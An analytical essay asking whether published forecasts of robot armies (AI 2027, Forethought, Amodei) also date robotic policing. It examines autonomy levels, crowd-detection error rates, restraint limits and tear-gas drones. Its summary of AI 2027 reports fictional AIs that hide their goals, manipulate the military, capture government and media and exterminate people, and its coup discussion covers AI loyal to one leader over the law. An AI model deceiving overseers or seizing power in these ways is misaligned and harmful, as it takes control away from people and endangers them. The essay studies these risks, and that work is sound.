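# Whether forecasts of robot armies also date robotic policing

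## What a robot army and a robotic police force would each have to do

A robot army is a force of robots and drones that can fight another state's military with few or no human soldiers. Robotic policing means robots doing the physical work of internal security, such as patrolling, stopping and arresting people, and controlling crowds. Some scenarios about the future of AI, including *AI 2027*, give rough dates for the mass production of military robots. Those dates can be used to forecast robotic policing only if machines that can beat an army can also police a street, which depends on what each job involves. The difference between the jobs is easiest to see by imagining the same machine doing both.

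In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian Droid TW 12.7, a ground vehicle with a machine gun, held a front-line crossroads for 45 days in place of an infantry team. Drones watched the approaches, and an operator about 10 kilometres away opened fire once they had confirmed a threat, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot drove forward each day and returned to cover each evening. Success was easy to recognise, because nobody got through and no Ukrainian died. Failure would have meant losing the crossroads. Losing the robot would have been a minor setback, since such vehicles cost $10,000 to $30,000. A burst that hit nobody was often acceptable, because part of the job was suppressive fire, which only has to keep the enemy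 under cover.

The same robot might instead face 5,000 demonstrators in a capital city, twenty of them throwing stones. If it opened fire and the square emptied, it would have held its position but failed horribly by any ordinary standard of policing. It would also fail if it did nothing while the twenty set fire to a ministry. It would succeed if the twenty stopped or were taken into custody, the other 4,980 went home unhurt, and the city worked as usual the next morning. The machine gun is close to useless for any of this. The robot would need a way to take hold of someone's arm without breaking it and a way to tell a phone from a pistol. It would also need to be there after dark, when the Droid had gone back under cover.

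For now, governments rely on human enforcers, the police, soldiers and guards whose cooperation they need to use force at home, and these people can refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that this is a real limit on present-day autocracies, since there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. He worries that a large enough swarm of autonomous armed drones would remove this limit, and that the same swarm could defeat any military in the world and suppress dissent at home "by following around every citizen". This is a brief version of the carry-over argument, which holds that the date of a robot army is also the date of robotic policing.

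Much of the forecasting depends on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the RAND research institute, defines it a little more strictly, as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. The paper compares robots to the arms and legs of a body and AI to its brain. Judging a crowd is mental work, so AGI might bring the judgement a police robot needs at the same time as the tactics a military robot needs. But somebody still has to build the robots' bodies, and one made to carry a machine gun across a field is poorly suited to making an arrest.

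### Three tasks at home

"Using robots against the population" covers at least three tasks, which differ in size and length by enormous factors.

One task is to seize the centre of power for a few days. This nearly happened in South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes an opposition spokeswoman who grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed; he backed down. Commanders also refused orders, and *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, says this probably prevented something worse. Robots would not have needed much skill to serve Yoon better than the soldiers did, because they would only have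 had to get through some doors and then block them.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview, the host Daniel Filan points out that countries are big and that people make and enforce laws in more than one building. He says it is unclear whether a coup means storming five buildings or winning over the rest of the military. If it means storming five buildings, and each takes a hundred robots, then 500 robots are enough, a tiny fraction of any robot army. But Davidson, using Ghana as his example, notes that many other parts of society had to cooperate for the country to function well after a coup. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might replace them too. If he is right, plotters will depend on people until automation extends far beyond the 500 robots needed to storm the buildings.

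Crushing an uprising is a larger task. It may take weeks or months across many cities, and some of the opponents may have guns. A ruler willing to kill on a large scale could use a robot army for this with little change, because the machines would be doing roughly what they were built to do. The carry-over argument looks most plausible in this case. It is weaker if the ruler wants to limit the damage to the country, or doesn't want soldiers, engineers and foreign allies to see a massacre.

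Another task is policing daily life for years. Most of this work is routine, such as traffic stops, burglaries, drunks, family quarrels and peaceful marches. Few of the people police meet on a given day are enemies of the state, and the work has to go on while people shop and commute. Amodei's drone behind every citizen would do only part of it. A drone can follow a man home, but something else has to go in after him and bring him out alive without harming his family.

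### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the robot and decides when it fires, as with the Droid at the crossroads. Under supervised autonomy, the robot does most of the task by itself while people watch, direct it and can step in. The traffic robots in Hangzhou work this way. They move between set positions without remote control while police monitor and dispatch them, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Under full autonomy, the robot carries out the whole task, including any decision to use force, with no person watching or approving.

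A single machine can have different levels of autonomy for different functions. In *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, Katola (2026) reports a maker's account of AI driving robots at the front, but driving is separate from choosing whom to shoot. Ukrainian officers told Washington Technology that people would stay part of the decision-making. So an army can have autonomous robots at the front even if a person still approves every shot.

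A government that fights with remotely controlled robots still needs people's consent, since an operator can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which three aerial and two ground vehicles, all with human operators, killed a five-man Russian squad with no infantry nearby. Robots do change the number of people needed. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could cut their need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and perhaps 80% later, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. For every 1,000 infantry, that would leave at least 700, and later perhaps 200. Operators and mechanics would add to these numbers, which count only infantry.

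Mechanics are an important part of a robot force. At the crossroads, the crew serviced the Droid every two days and spent about four hours preparing it for battle at first and two hours later on, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. For a crude calculation with made-up round numbers, suppose a police force has to keep 10,000 robots on the streets.

- With one operator for each robot, it needs 10,000 operators on duty, which is no saving at all on 10,000 officers.
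- If autonomy improves until one person can supervise twenty robots, it needs 500.
- If each robot also takes a crew two hours every second day, that is 5,000 jobs and 10,000 crew-hours a day, or 1,250 crews working eight-hour shifts.

On these numbers, the workshop crews outnumber the supervisors by more than two to one, and full autonomy on the street would not reduce the need for them. A government can therefore automate its patrols and still depend on its mechanics, although a police robot that nobody shoots at should need less maintenance than the Droid did, and robots may one day repair other robots.

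Smaller numbers do make a difference, because 500 loyal people are easier to find, pay and watch than 10,000. Tokson makes this argument about automated police forces in general, and extends it to the extreme case in which one person controls the system and dominates an area without any human supporters. Similarly, Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". A machine built to obey will not hesitate to follow orders, but a developer could also train a system to refuse unlawful commands. Tokson's claim that automated systems will not hesitate is therefore too broad, and Forethought is more careful in describing the danger as AI that is unconstrained or personally loyal. Under full autonomy, then, much depends on who trains the system and who can change it.

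### Four meanings of "when"

The date in a forecast that "robots will replace riot police by 2035" could refer to any of four things. The example used here to distinguish them is the task of clearing a sit-down protest from a public square without serious injuries. The country and years are imaginary.

| Kind of date | What has to be true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | A robot can do the task well enough | 2028: a prototype carries a limp adult to a van, again and again, without hurting anyone |
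| Supply date | Enough such robots exist to do the task across the country | 2031: every large town has a unit |
| Permission date | The law, or those in command, allow robots to do it | 2034: parliament passes an act |
| Replacement date | The task could go on if human enforcers refused to take part | 2037: the robots could clear squares with every officer on strike |

Two forecasters may agree about every row of the table even if one answers "2028" and the other "2037". They can also give the same date and disagree badly, as they would if both said "2031" but one meant supply and the other meant replacement.

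For a given task, supply cannot come before capability, but both can arrive on the same day if the robots are already built and lack only the software. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots might be a software update away from serving an AI-enabled adversary, and an update from the owner would work the same way. Replacement cannot come before capability, supply or permission, and it may come much later because robots still need operators and mechanics.

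The date of permission can move more freely, partly because two different authorities can grant it. The first police killing by robot took place in Dallas in 2016, when officers ended a standoff with a sniper by having a robot set off explosives (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). The commanders on the scene allowed it that day. San Francisco's supervisors gave formal approval six years later, then reversed it the following week. A legislature can also delay permission however good the robots become, and *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia 2026) describes the kind of law that would do this. But a ruler who has already stopped obeying the law can grant permission with a single order.

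The same gaps appear in war. Robots reached the capability date for holding a crossroads by remote control in 2025. The evidence that they can take ground from the enemy without soldiers is much less clear. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated that assault. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukrainian factories are producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later wave could succeed. He may be right, but his argument is about supply, and Russia is producing weapons too.

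### What policing needs that war does not

Policing departs from war in four requirements, and any of them could pull the two sets of dates apart.

- **Discriminating force.** Police have to stop a violent few without hurting the peaceful people around them, and an error in either direction is costly: as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues about predictive systems, false alarms bring backlash and missed threats leave blind spots.
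- **Constant presence.** An army can gather its machines where the fighting is, while a police force has to reach every district at every hour, year after year.
- **Legal cover.** The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, and the rules for police permit killing only to protect life, so a robot that is lawful at the front may be unlawful on a street.
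- **Public acceptance.** Police rely on witnesses, on tips and on drivers who pull over when told to, and people who detest the robots can withhold all of that.

How much each of these requirements matters depends on the task. A plotter who needs to hold five buildings for three days can ignore most of them. Someone crushing an uprising by slaughter can ignore discrimination and the law, at least for a while, but needs robots in many cities at once. Any government that means to police a country for decades has to deal with presence and discrimination, but how far it can do without law and consent varies greatly between a democracy and a dictatorship.

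## What the published forecasts date, and for what purpose

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in late 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with an AI that secretly has its own goals. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts that AI down and builds a safer one. In both endings, factories produce robots on a huge scale in 2028. *AI 2027* estimates their output, so it is a natural place to look for the date of a robot army.

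In the race ending, the robots result from an arms race. In 2028 OpenBrain's latest AI, Agent-5, convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist whatever China could produce within a few months. The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. American commanders set aside their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop. Both countries then create special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the government waives red tape. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

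Only a fraction of those robots would be soldiers. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, while some makes consumer goods and some makes weapons. The authors don't give the military share, but they estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year without any outside trade. If robot output grew at that rate from the start of 2029, the zones would make about 17 million robots that year. If one in ten were a weapon, a made-up share used only for illustration, the armed forces would get 1.7 million robots, and more than 15 million others would be welding, digging and carrying.

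In the slowdown ending, robot output is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028, half a year sooner, and the estimate is explained in more detail. American factories build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. The precedent is the Second World War, when car plants switched to making planes and tanks. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the switch goes about five times faster because superintelligent AI talks to every supplier by phone and watches every factory worker through a camera. At one robot per car, a million a month would still take the whole American car industry, although a small robot needs much less metal and labour than a car. The million also includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, and many of these machines are fixed in place.

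Although the Pentagon gets first priority on these robots, the robot army of May 2028 is "much smaller than human armies" and depends on better technology, mainly drones and missiles. By 2029, in the race ending, the two sides have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones, and new interceptors for nuclear missiles. Whether the robot army arrives in 2028 or 2029 therefore depends on how capable it must be to count as an army. The two robot armies never fight each other, because America and China make a deal in both endings, so the forecast doesn't show how either would perform against another state's military.

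### Police and protest in the two endings

Nobody has to police the population in the race ending, because the AI wins people over. Copies of Agent-5 in government manage the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced, and they live on a generous basic income with extraordinary entertainment. Most people dismiss the remaining critics as cranks. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the spread of factories into inhabited areas would have met resistance earlier, but by 2030 the AI has captured the government and the media, and it gets permission with little trouble. A few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. This is the only large-scale use of force against civilians in this ending, and extermination does not require the restraint that policing does.

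The slowdown ending comes closer to describing robotic policing. In March 2028 most Americans want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20%. Politicians promise a safety net, and the mood improves after a treaty with China. By 2029 cities are clean and safe. The government has a superintelligent surveillance system that "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime", and the AI's skill at public relations quiets much of the dissent. The ending doesn't specify who makes the arrests, so the police of 2029 could be robots, humans acting on the system's tips, or both.

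In *AI 2027*, pro-democracy protests spread across China around 2030. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt, and a bloodless coup follows with the help of drones. This is the only passage in the scenario that could supply a date for automated repression, and the date would be a poor one because the suppression fails through the AI systems' disloyalty. *AI 2027* does not specify whether loyal machines could have dispersed the protesters, or whether the government was relying on robots at all.

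An appendix on power grabs links armies to domestic control more directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human military, hard power depends on who controls the AI and no longer on what human soldiers are willing to fight for. A dictator who came to power this way could have "a fully loyal AI security service". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, adds in a summary that such rulers could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies. Neither passage gives a year for the security service. It is also unclear whether the service would include robots, since the phrase could also describe an AI that reads everyone's messages.

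### How the authors have revised their dates

The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts several times. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

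After that the dates moved earlier again. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The largest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how fast Anthropic is progressing. They take it to mean that AI is already speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the schedule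 in *AI 2027*.

These updates revise the dates for automated coding, automated research and white-collar work, but not for police patrols. They don't give a revised date for robots, so readers have to work one out. In the original scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the zones reach a million robots a month about a year later. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the original pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Adding the same year gives mid-2030 for the robots. Under the November forecasts, superintelligence by the end of 2027 is possible again, which would return the robot date to the end of 2028. The implied robot date has therefore moved a year and a half later and back again within nine months, without any news about robot production.

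The year between superintelligence and a million robots a month is probably the least certain part of the calculation. It rests on the guess that superintelligent AI could convert industry about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. At the wartime speed, that one year would become five, and production would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2032 even if superintelligence arrived on time. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their guess reasonable but very uncertain, and better measurements of how fast AI writes code do little to test it.

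The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, but it can't simply replace the old robot dates because it is mainly a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay it until 2040. Any robots come from factories under a treaty, whereas the earlier figures for 2028 depend on two governments waiving their own rules out of fear of each other.

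### Forethought on coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) studies how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but it also thinks that pressure from rivals could easily lead to rushed adoption. In one of its illustrations, tensions with another power are rising, and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, wanting only to keep up with that power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

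Forethought works from the date at which AI surpasses top human experts. It reports that many researchers and industry leaders think this could plausibly happen within 5 or 10 years of April 2025, so by 2030 or 2035. It defines this AI as also able to do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, so it needs no separate date for those robots. It gives no year for robot police. It acknowledges that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

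Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion is usually several hundred soldiers, so a few battalions might be two or three thousand. A robot force of that size would be useless in a war against China or the United States. If it is enough for a coup, plotters could use robots to seize a government years before a robot army was ready to fight another state. But a few battalions win because the rest of the army stays in barracks, and nobody knows whether human soldiers would stay there if the battalions in the capital were machines.

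Forethought's discussion of the period after a coup is mostly about labour. Civil disobedience and strikes might stop working, because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI. This could be a powerful way to control a population without police. But as with Davidson's example of Ghana, it requires far more automation than the coup itself, because machines would have to run the power stations, hospitals and railways.

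### Amodei's swarm

Amodei still makes the boldest claim, that a single swarm would do the work of both an army and a police force. In his January 2026 essay, he imagines millions or billions of fully automated armed drones. A powerful AI would control them locally, and an even more powerful one would coordinate them across the world. He expects AI research to make one country's drones far better than everyone else's by speeding up their manufacture, improving how they manoeuvre and protecting them against electronic attack. He acknowledges that drone warfare in Ukraine was not yet fully autonomous and was a tiny fraction of what he has in mind.

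Amodei dates the AI that would make the swarm possible, but not the swarm itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his belief that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will arrive within a year or two, which would be 2027 or 2028. A billion drones would still have to be built in factories, and he doesn't estimate how long that would take. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports a later, smaller version of the warning, from March 2026, in which one person commands ten million drones. In a country with the population of the United States, each drone would have more than thirty people to follow.

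Amodei's case for the swarm's power over civilians is stronger if it works by fear. A drone that can kill anyone who joins a protest may never have to arrest anybody, because nobody will go. The ruler must know whom to threaten, and Amodei expects a separate tool, AI surveillance, to list everyone who disagrees with the government. He adds AI propaganda, which would leave fewer people to threaten. With those tools, the swarm might well stop an uprising. It would do much less to prevent burglary or drunken fights, since few rulers would want to kill people for such things and the public would soon learn that the threat was empty.

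### Whether anyone dates robotic policing separately

None of these works gives internal security a date of its own. The most explicit mention of robot police is in a passage about a dictator with superintelligence, quoted in 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*: "Millions of AI-controlled robotic law enforcement agents could police their populace". The passage gives no year. It later refers to "the robotic military and police force" as if the two were a single organisation, which is a substantial claim that a reader could easily miss.

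Separate dates for robotic policing may exist elsewhere. Police agencies publish their own reports on future technology, and *Robots of War* (2025), a blog post, discusses one from Europol, the EU's police agency. The post is mostly about surveillance and the danger that criminals and terrorists will get drones and AI. Still, people who buy equipment for the police are more likely than people who write about superintelligence to forecast when police will use robots for ordinary work.

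### The carry-over argument

Since the forecasts date robots, or only AI, anyone who wants a date for robotic policing has to add some steps. The carry-over argument supplies them:

1. The forecasts date a large stock of capable robots.
2. Those robots are general-purpose.
3. A force that can defeat an army can control a population.
4. Nothing else delays the use of the robots at home.

Therefore the date of a robot army is also the date of robotic policing.

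No single author makes the whole argument in this form. Each of them supplies parts of it.

| | Large stock of capable robots | General-purpose robots | Defeating an army is enough to control a population | Nothing else delays use at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Assert it, for 2028 | Assert it for some of the robots | Assume something close to it in the appendix on power grabs | Leave it out |
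| Forethought | Assumes it, with a date only for AI | Assumes it, by definition | Asserts only that a small force can seize power | Rejects it, since it expects scrutiny and recommends rules |
| Amodei | Assumes it, with no year for the swarm | Asserts that the same drones could do both jobs | Asserts it | Rejects it for democracies, though he fears their safeguards will fail |

The claim that the robots are general-purpose holds best for the least military ones. By May 2028, in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement. One of them can pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak by walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee. Police officers also have to enter unfamiliar houses, though they may meet resistance there. Missiles and insect-sized drones that poison people are no use for this work. If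 any date in the scenario carries over to policing, it should be the date of the robot workforce. That date nearly coincides with the date of the robot army because the same zones make both kinds of machine. The two dates could be far apart in a country whose army bought mostly drones.

The robots' software is more general than their bodies. Large AIs in data centres can steer them over the internet, so the same AI could run a building site one day and a patrol the next. Without a connection, the robots fall back on smaller AIs that are smart enough for most simple jobs. That might be adequate for standing at a door, but it would be worrying if the network failed while a robot was making an arrest.

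*AI 2027* itself contains evidence that other factors could delay use at home. The governments waive red tape inside the special economic zones, where the factories are. Outside them, new medicines reach patients faster than ever but still "excruciatingly" slowly, because they must pass the American drug regulator, even though people badly want them and a superintelligence helps with the paperwork. A robot allowed to use force on citizens would presumably face at least as many objections. Amodei also seems to expect legal barriers to matter, because he advocates new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. We can't infer much about a dictatorship from either example, because the ruler could waive the rules everywhere at once.

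The four premises also leave out the mechanics and factory workers who maintain and build the robots. In the slowdown ending, factories still run around the clock in the summer of 2028 with shifts of newly recruited people. If those workers stopped working, a government with robot patrols could lose its supply of new robots and spare parts. The replacement date could come before factories can run without people, but a government could not count on ruling for decades with a force that wears out in a year or two.

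If all four premises are true, they show only that robotic policing could begin no later than the robot army arrives. It might begin sooner, because a police force could buy some of the first humanoids that can open a door and hold a person's arm, while an army that has to defeat China would need machines that can survive an artillery barrage. The argument gives a single date only if we also assume that nobody will build or buy police robots before the army has its own.

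## Using limited force in a crowd

The carry-over argument works only if a force able to defeat an army can also control a population. This is true if control just means the power to kill. But policing takes discriminating force, which means picking out the right person, using the least force that works, and stopping when the person complies. Armies also need to do these things to some degree, but in most wars they are easier to do.

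### The three skills in a square and at the front

To pick out the right person in a crowd, a robot has to go by what people are doing. Stone-throwers dress like everyone around them, and one may drop his stone and become harmless before the robot reaches him. Soldiers mostly look for members of the enemy's forces, and membership is easier to see and lasts longer. A man climbing out of an enemy trench is almost certainly an enemy soldier, and he will probably still be one tomorrow. But when fighters take off their uniforms, soldiers must read people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out. An army therefore needs much of the skill that police need if it has to clear cities, but it could win a war across open fields or at sea without it.

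Choosing the least force that works is a bigger part of policing than of war. Police officers can escalate from a word to a hand on the arm, a shield, pepper spray, a baton and finally a gun, and they often have to guess how far they need to go. Turkish police tried the mildest option by drone in August 2026, when they used drones with loudspeakers to disperse people drinking in public, according to bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026). A military commander also chooses among weapons and has to think about nearby civilians, but he doesn't have to use the mildest weapon on an enemy rifleman. Killing the rifleman with an expensive missile would only waste money. So a military robot can be very useful with a single weapon, as the Droid was with its machine gun.

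A police robot has to recognise when a person complies and stop using force, much as a military robot has to recognise surrender. Human Rights Watch (2025) doubts that autonomous weapon systems could judge whether an injured soldier has surrendered, and the same doubt applies to a protester on the ground with his hands half raised. The main difference is that a police robot would have to get this right many times in a shift, because most people comply when police stop them, while many soldiers fight for months without anyone surrendering to them. A man lying face down under a robot's weight may also thrash about because he can't breathe, and a robot that mistakes this for defiance will press harder.

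### Why the same detector does worse in a crowd

Suppose a crowd of 10,000 contains 20 violent people, and a camera system classifies both violent and peaceful people correctly 99% of the time. It will flag about 20 violent people and about 100 peaceful ones (1% of 9,980), so only about one flag in six will be correct.

Suppose that the same system watches a combat zone with 1,000 people in it, 900 of them fighters. It will flag 891 fighters and one civilian, so about 999 flags in 1,000 will be correct. The system is no more accurate than before, but it makes fewer false flags because there are so few civilians in the combat zone.

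| | People present | Violent people or fighters | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10,000 | 20 | about 20 | about 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Combat zone | 1,000 | 900 | 891 | 1 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Town with a few fighters | 1,000 | 50 | about 50 | about 10 | 5 in 6 |

The town in the last row shows that war can have the same problem, but the gap between a demonstration and open battle is still enormous. At the demonstration, 999 flags in 1,000 would be correct only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one peaceful person in 450,000. An army could therefore be right to trust a detector that would be disastrous if its own country's police used it.

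One remedy is to have the robots act only on people whom the system has flagged twice. If its errors are independent, the number of peaceful people targeted falls from 100 to one, and nearly all of the 20 violent people are still on the list. But the errors may not be independent. Human Rights Watch notes that peaceful protesters wear gas masks, helmets and hoods, and that some carry mock weapons as part of their message. A system that mistakes a cardboard rifle for a real one may repeat the mistake on every check. If half of the 100 mistakes come from lasting features like these, a second check leaves about 50 of them, and more than two-thirds of the flags are still wrong. Repeated checks can even increase the number of mistakes if the robots act on any single flag. With independent errors, a system that checked everyone once a minute under that rule would target about 4,500 peaceful people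 in an hour.

Human confirmation is probably a better remedy. Checking 120 flags at half a minute each takes one person an hour, or six people ten minutes. If the checkers are right 95% of the time, they will confirm the flags on about 19 violent people and 5 peaceful ones, so about four in five confirmed flags will be correct. The checkers might do worse if they see the machine's result first and trust it, especially while people are throwing bottles. They could also refuse to take part, though six willing people shouldn't be hard to find.

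A government could also have its robots ignore who looks dangerous and react only to conduct, such as throwing a stone. This should help a lot, because a thrown stone is easier to see than a violent intention. But the base-rate problem remains. Suppose each of the 10,000 people makes ten movements in an afternoon that look a bit like a throw, such as waving a flag or tossing a friend a bottle of water. If the system misreads one such movement in a thousand, it will again raise 100 false alarms. And when a protester hits back at an attacker, the blow alone doesn't show who started the fight.

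The harm these errors do depends on how the robot responds to a flag. If it moves closer and asks a question, 100 wrong flags are a nuisance, but if it fires a baton round, it will shoot about five peaceful people for every violent one. Choosing the right level of force can therefore make up for some mistakes in judging who is violent.

### Whether machines can judge a crowd

Human Rights Watch (2014) published the first detailed assessment of fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement, and its 2025 report develops its argument against them. Part of that argument is factual and concerns how officers judge when and how to use force. To know whether force is necessary, an officer has to interpret tone of voice, facial expressions and other subtle cues, and Human Rights Watch argues that a machine without emotions can't predict the emotions or actions of others. To judge how much force is proportionate,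 an officer considers factors such as a suspect's mental state and demands, which are hard to turn into numbers. To avoid using force at all, officers appeal to a person's reason, feelings and interests, and Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of a machine defusing a standoff as a human could.

The report also warns that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine. They may show fear or anxiety that they wouldn't show to an officer, and the machine may classify this as a threat. If that happens often, a detector that did well on footage of people facing human police would do worse on robots, because people would behave differently around them.

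The claim about calming people down looks the most dated, because AI models now hold long, fluent conversations and finding the right words is no longer the main obstacle. It's less clear whether a frightened person would listen to a machine that is pointing a weapon at them.

The evidence from 2026 supports Human Rights Watch more strongly on perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench*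 (2026), a set of 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, including visual tracking, also found consistent weaknesses. A robot that loses track of which man in a crowd threw a stone no longer has grounds to use force on any of them.

For comparison, a detector that was right 97% of the time would flag about 300 peaceful people in the crowd of 10,000, and only one flag in sixteen would be correct. We can't apply the score directly to a crowd, though. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary scenes. They also used single prompts, with no moving crowd and no chance to wait for a better view. With four tries, the five best models could get every family of related questions right at least once. The models' mistakes were mostly lapses, and a system can catch some of them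 by comparing several looks.

Robots can also be compared with human police, whose record isn't very good. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights (2023), two groups that study crowd-control weapons, counted more than 119,000 people injured by tear gas and other chemical irritants at protests since 2015, and at least 2,190 injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles. Human Rights Watch accepts that people often commit terrible abuses. But Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of its 2025 report, argues in Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that machines would be worse, because people can uphold rights, while machines can't comply with them or understand the consequences of their actions. This is partly a moral argument. As a prediction about injuries, it leaves out that a robot can be hit without a person being hurt. An officer who thinks a man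 is about to stab him may shoot, but a robot could let the man stab it, and its owner would pay for the repairs.

Human Rights Watch goes further and thinks it implausible that autonomous weapons could ever do what the right to life requires. Anyone who accepts the forecasts of AGI has to disagree with at least part of this, since judging a crowd is mental work. If machines turn out to be unable to do it, AGI as defined here is further away than the forecasts imply. Either way, a robot army could win a war in open country without this skill, using the perception that models had in 2026 or much less.

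### Taking hold of someone

Better judgement won't help much if the robot has no gentle way to act on it. Robots that handle people have mostly come from care work. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a robot that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. The patient wants to be in the wheelchair and keeps fairly still, whereas a drunk man who doesn't want to get into a van will twist, kick and go limp, perhaps all within a few seconds.

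ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 safety specification for factory robots that work beside people, limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is meant to prevent pain in an accidental collision, and a robot that kept to it would have trouble holding down a healthy adult who was trying to get up. A police robot would have to deliberately exceed the limit and then ease off at the right moment, which depends on the person's age, health and position, and on whether the person is still breathing properly.

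Engineers can test a machine gun by firing at targets on a range all day, but to test a restraint robot they need volunteers who struggle realistically, including old and sick people if the robot will meet them on the street. Simulation and crash-test dummies could replace some of these trials, and a superintelligence might need far fewer of them than human engineers do. The need for volunteers therefore doesn't justify expecting decades of delay, but it does make it doubtful that robots will be able to carry a limp protester as soon as they can hold a trench.

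### Tear gas from drones and turrets

Police and soldiers have already used machines to apply less-lethal force to crowds. None of the known cases shows a machine choosing targets by itself, but the cases do show how much harm to bystanders governments have been willing to accept.

In March 2018, Israel's Border Police used drones to drop tear gas on protesters in Gaza. A spokesman confirmed the drops and called them one of the first operational uses of the technology, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). An estimated 30,000 people demonstrated near the border that day. In May, Al-Haq (2018), a Palestinian human rights group, documented drones carrying gas well inside the protest camps. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel* describes a drone dropping gas on a tent about 500 metres from the border, where there were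 women and children who weren't protesting. A UN commission found that another drone had gassed a clearly marked field hospital.

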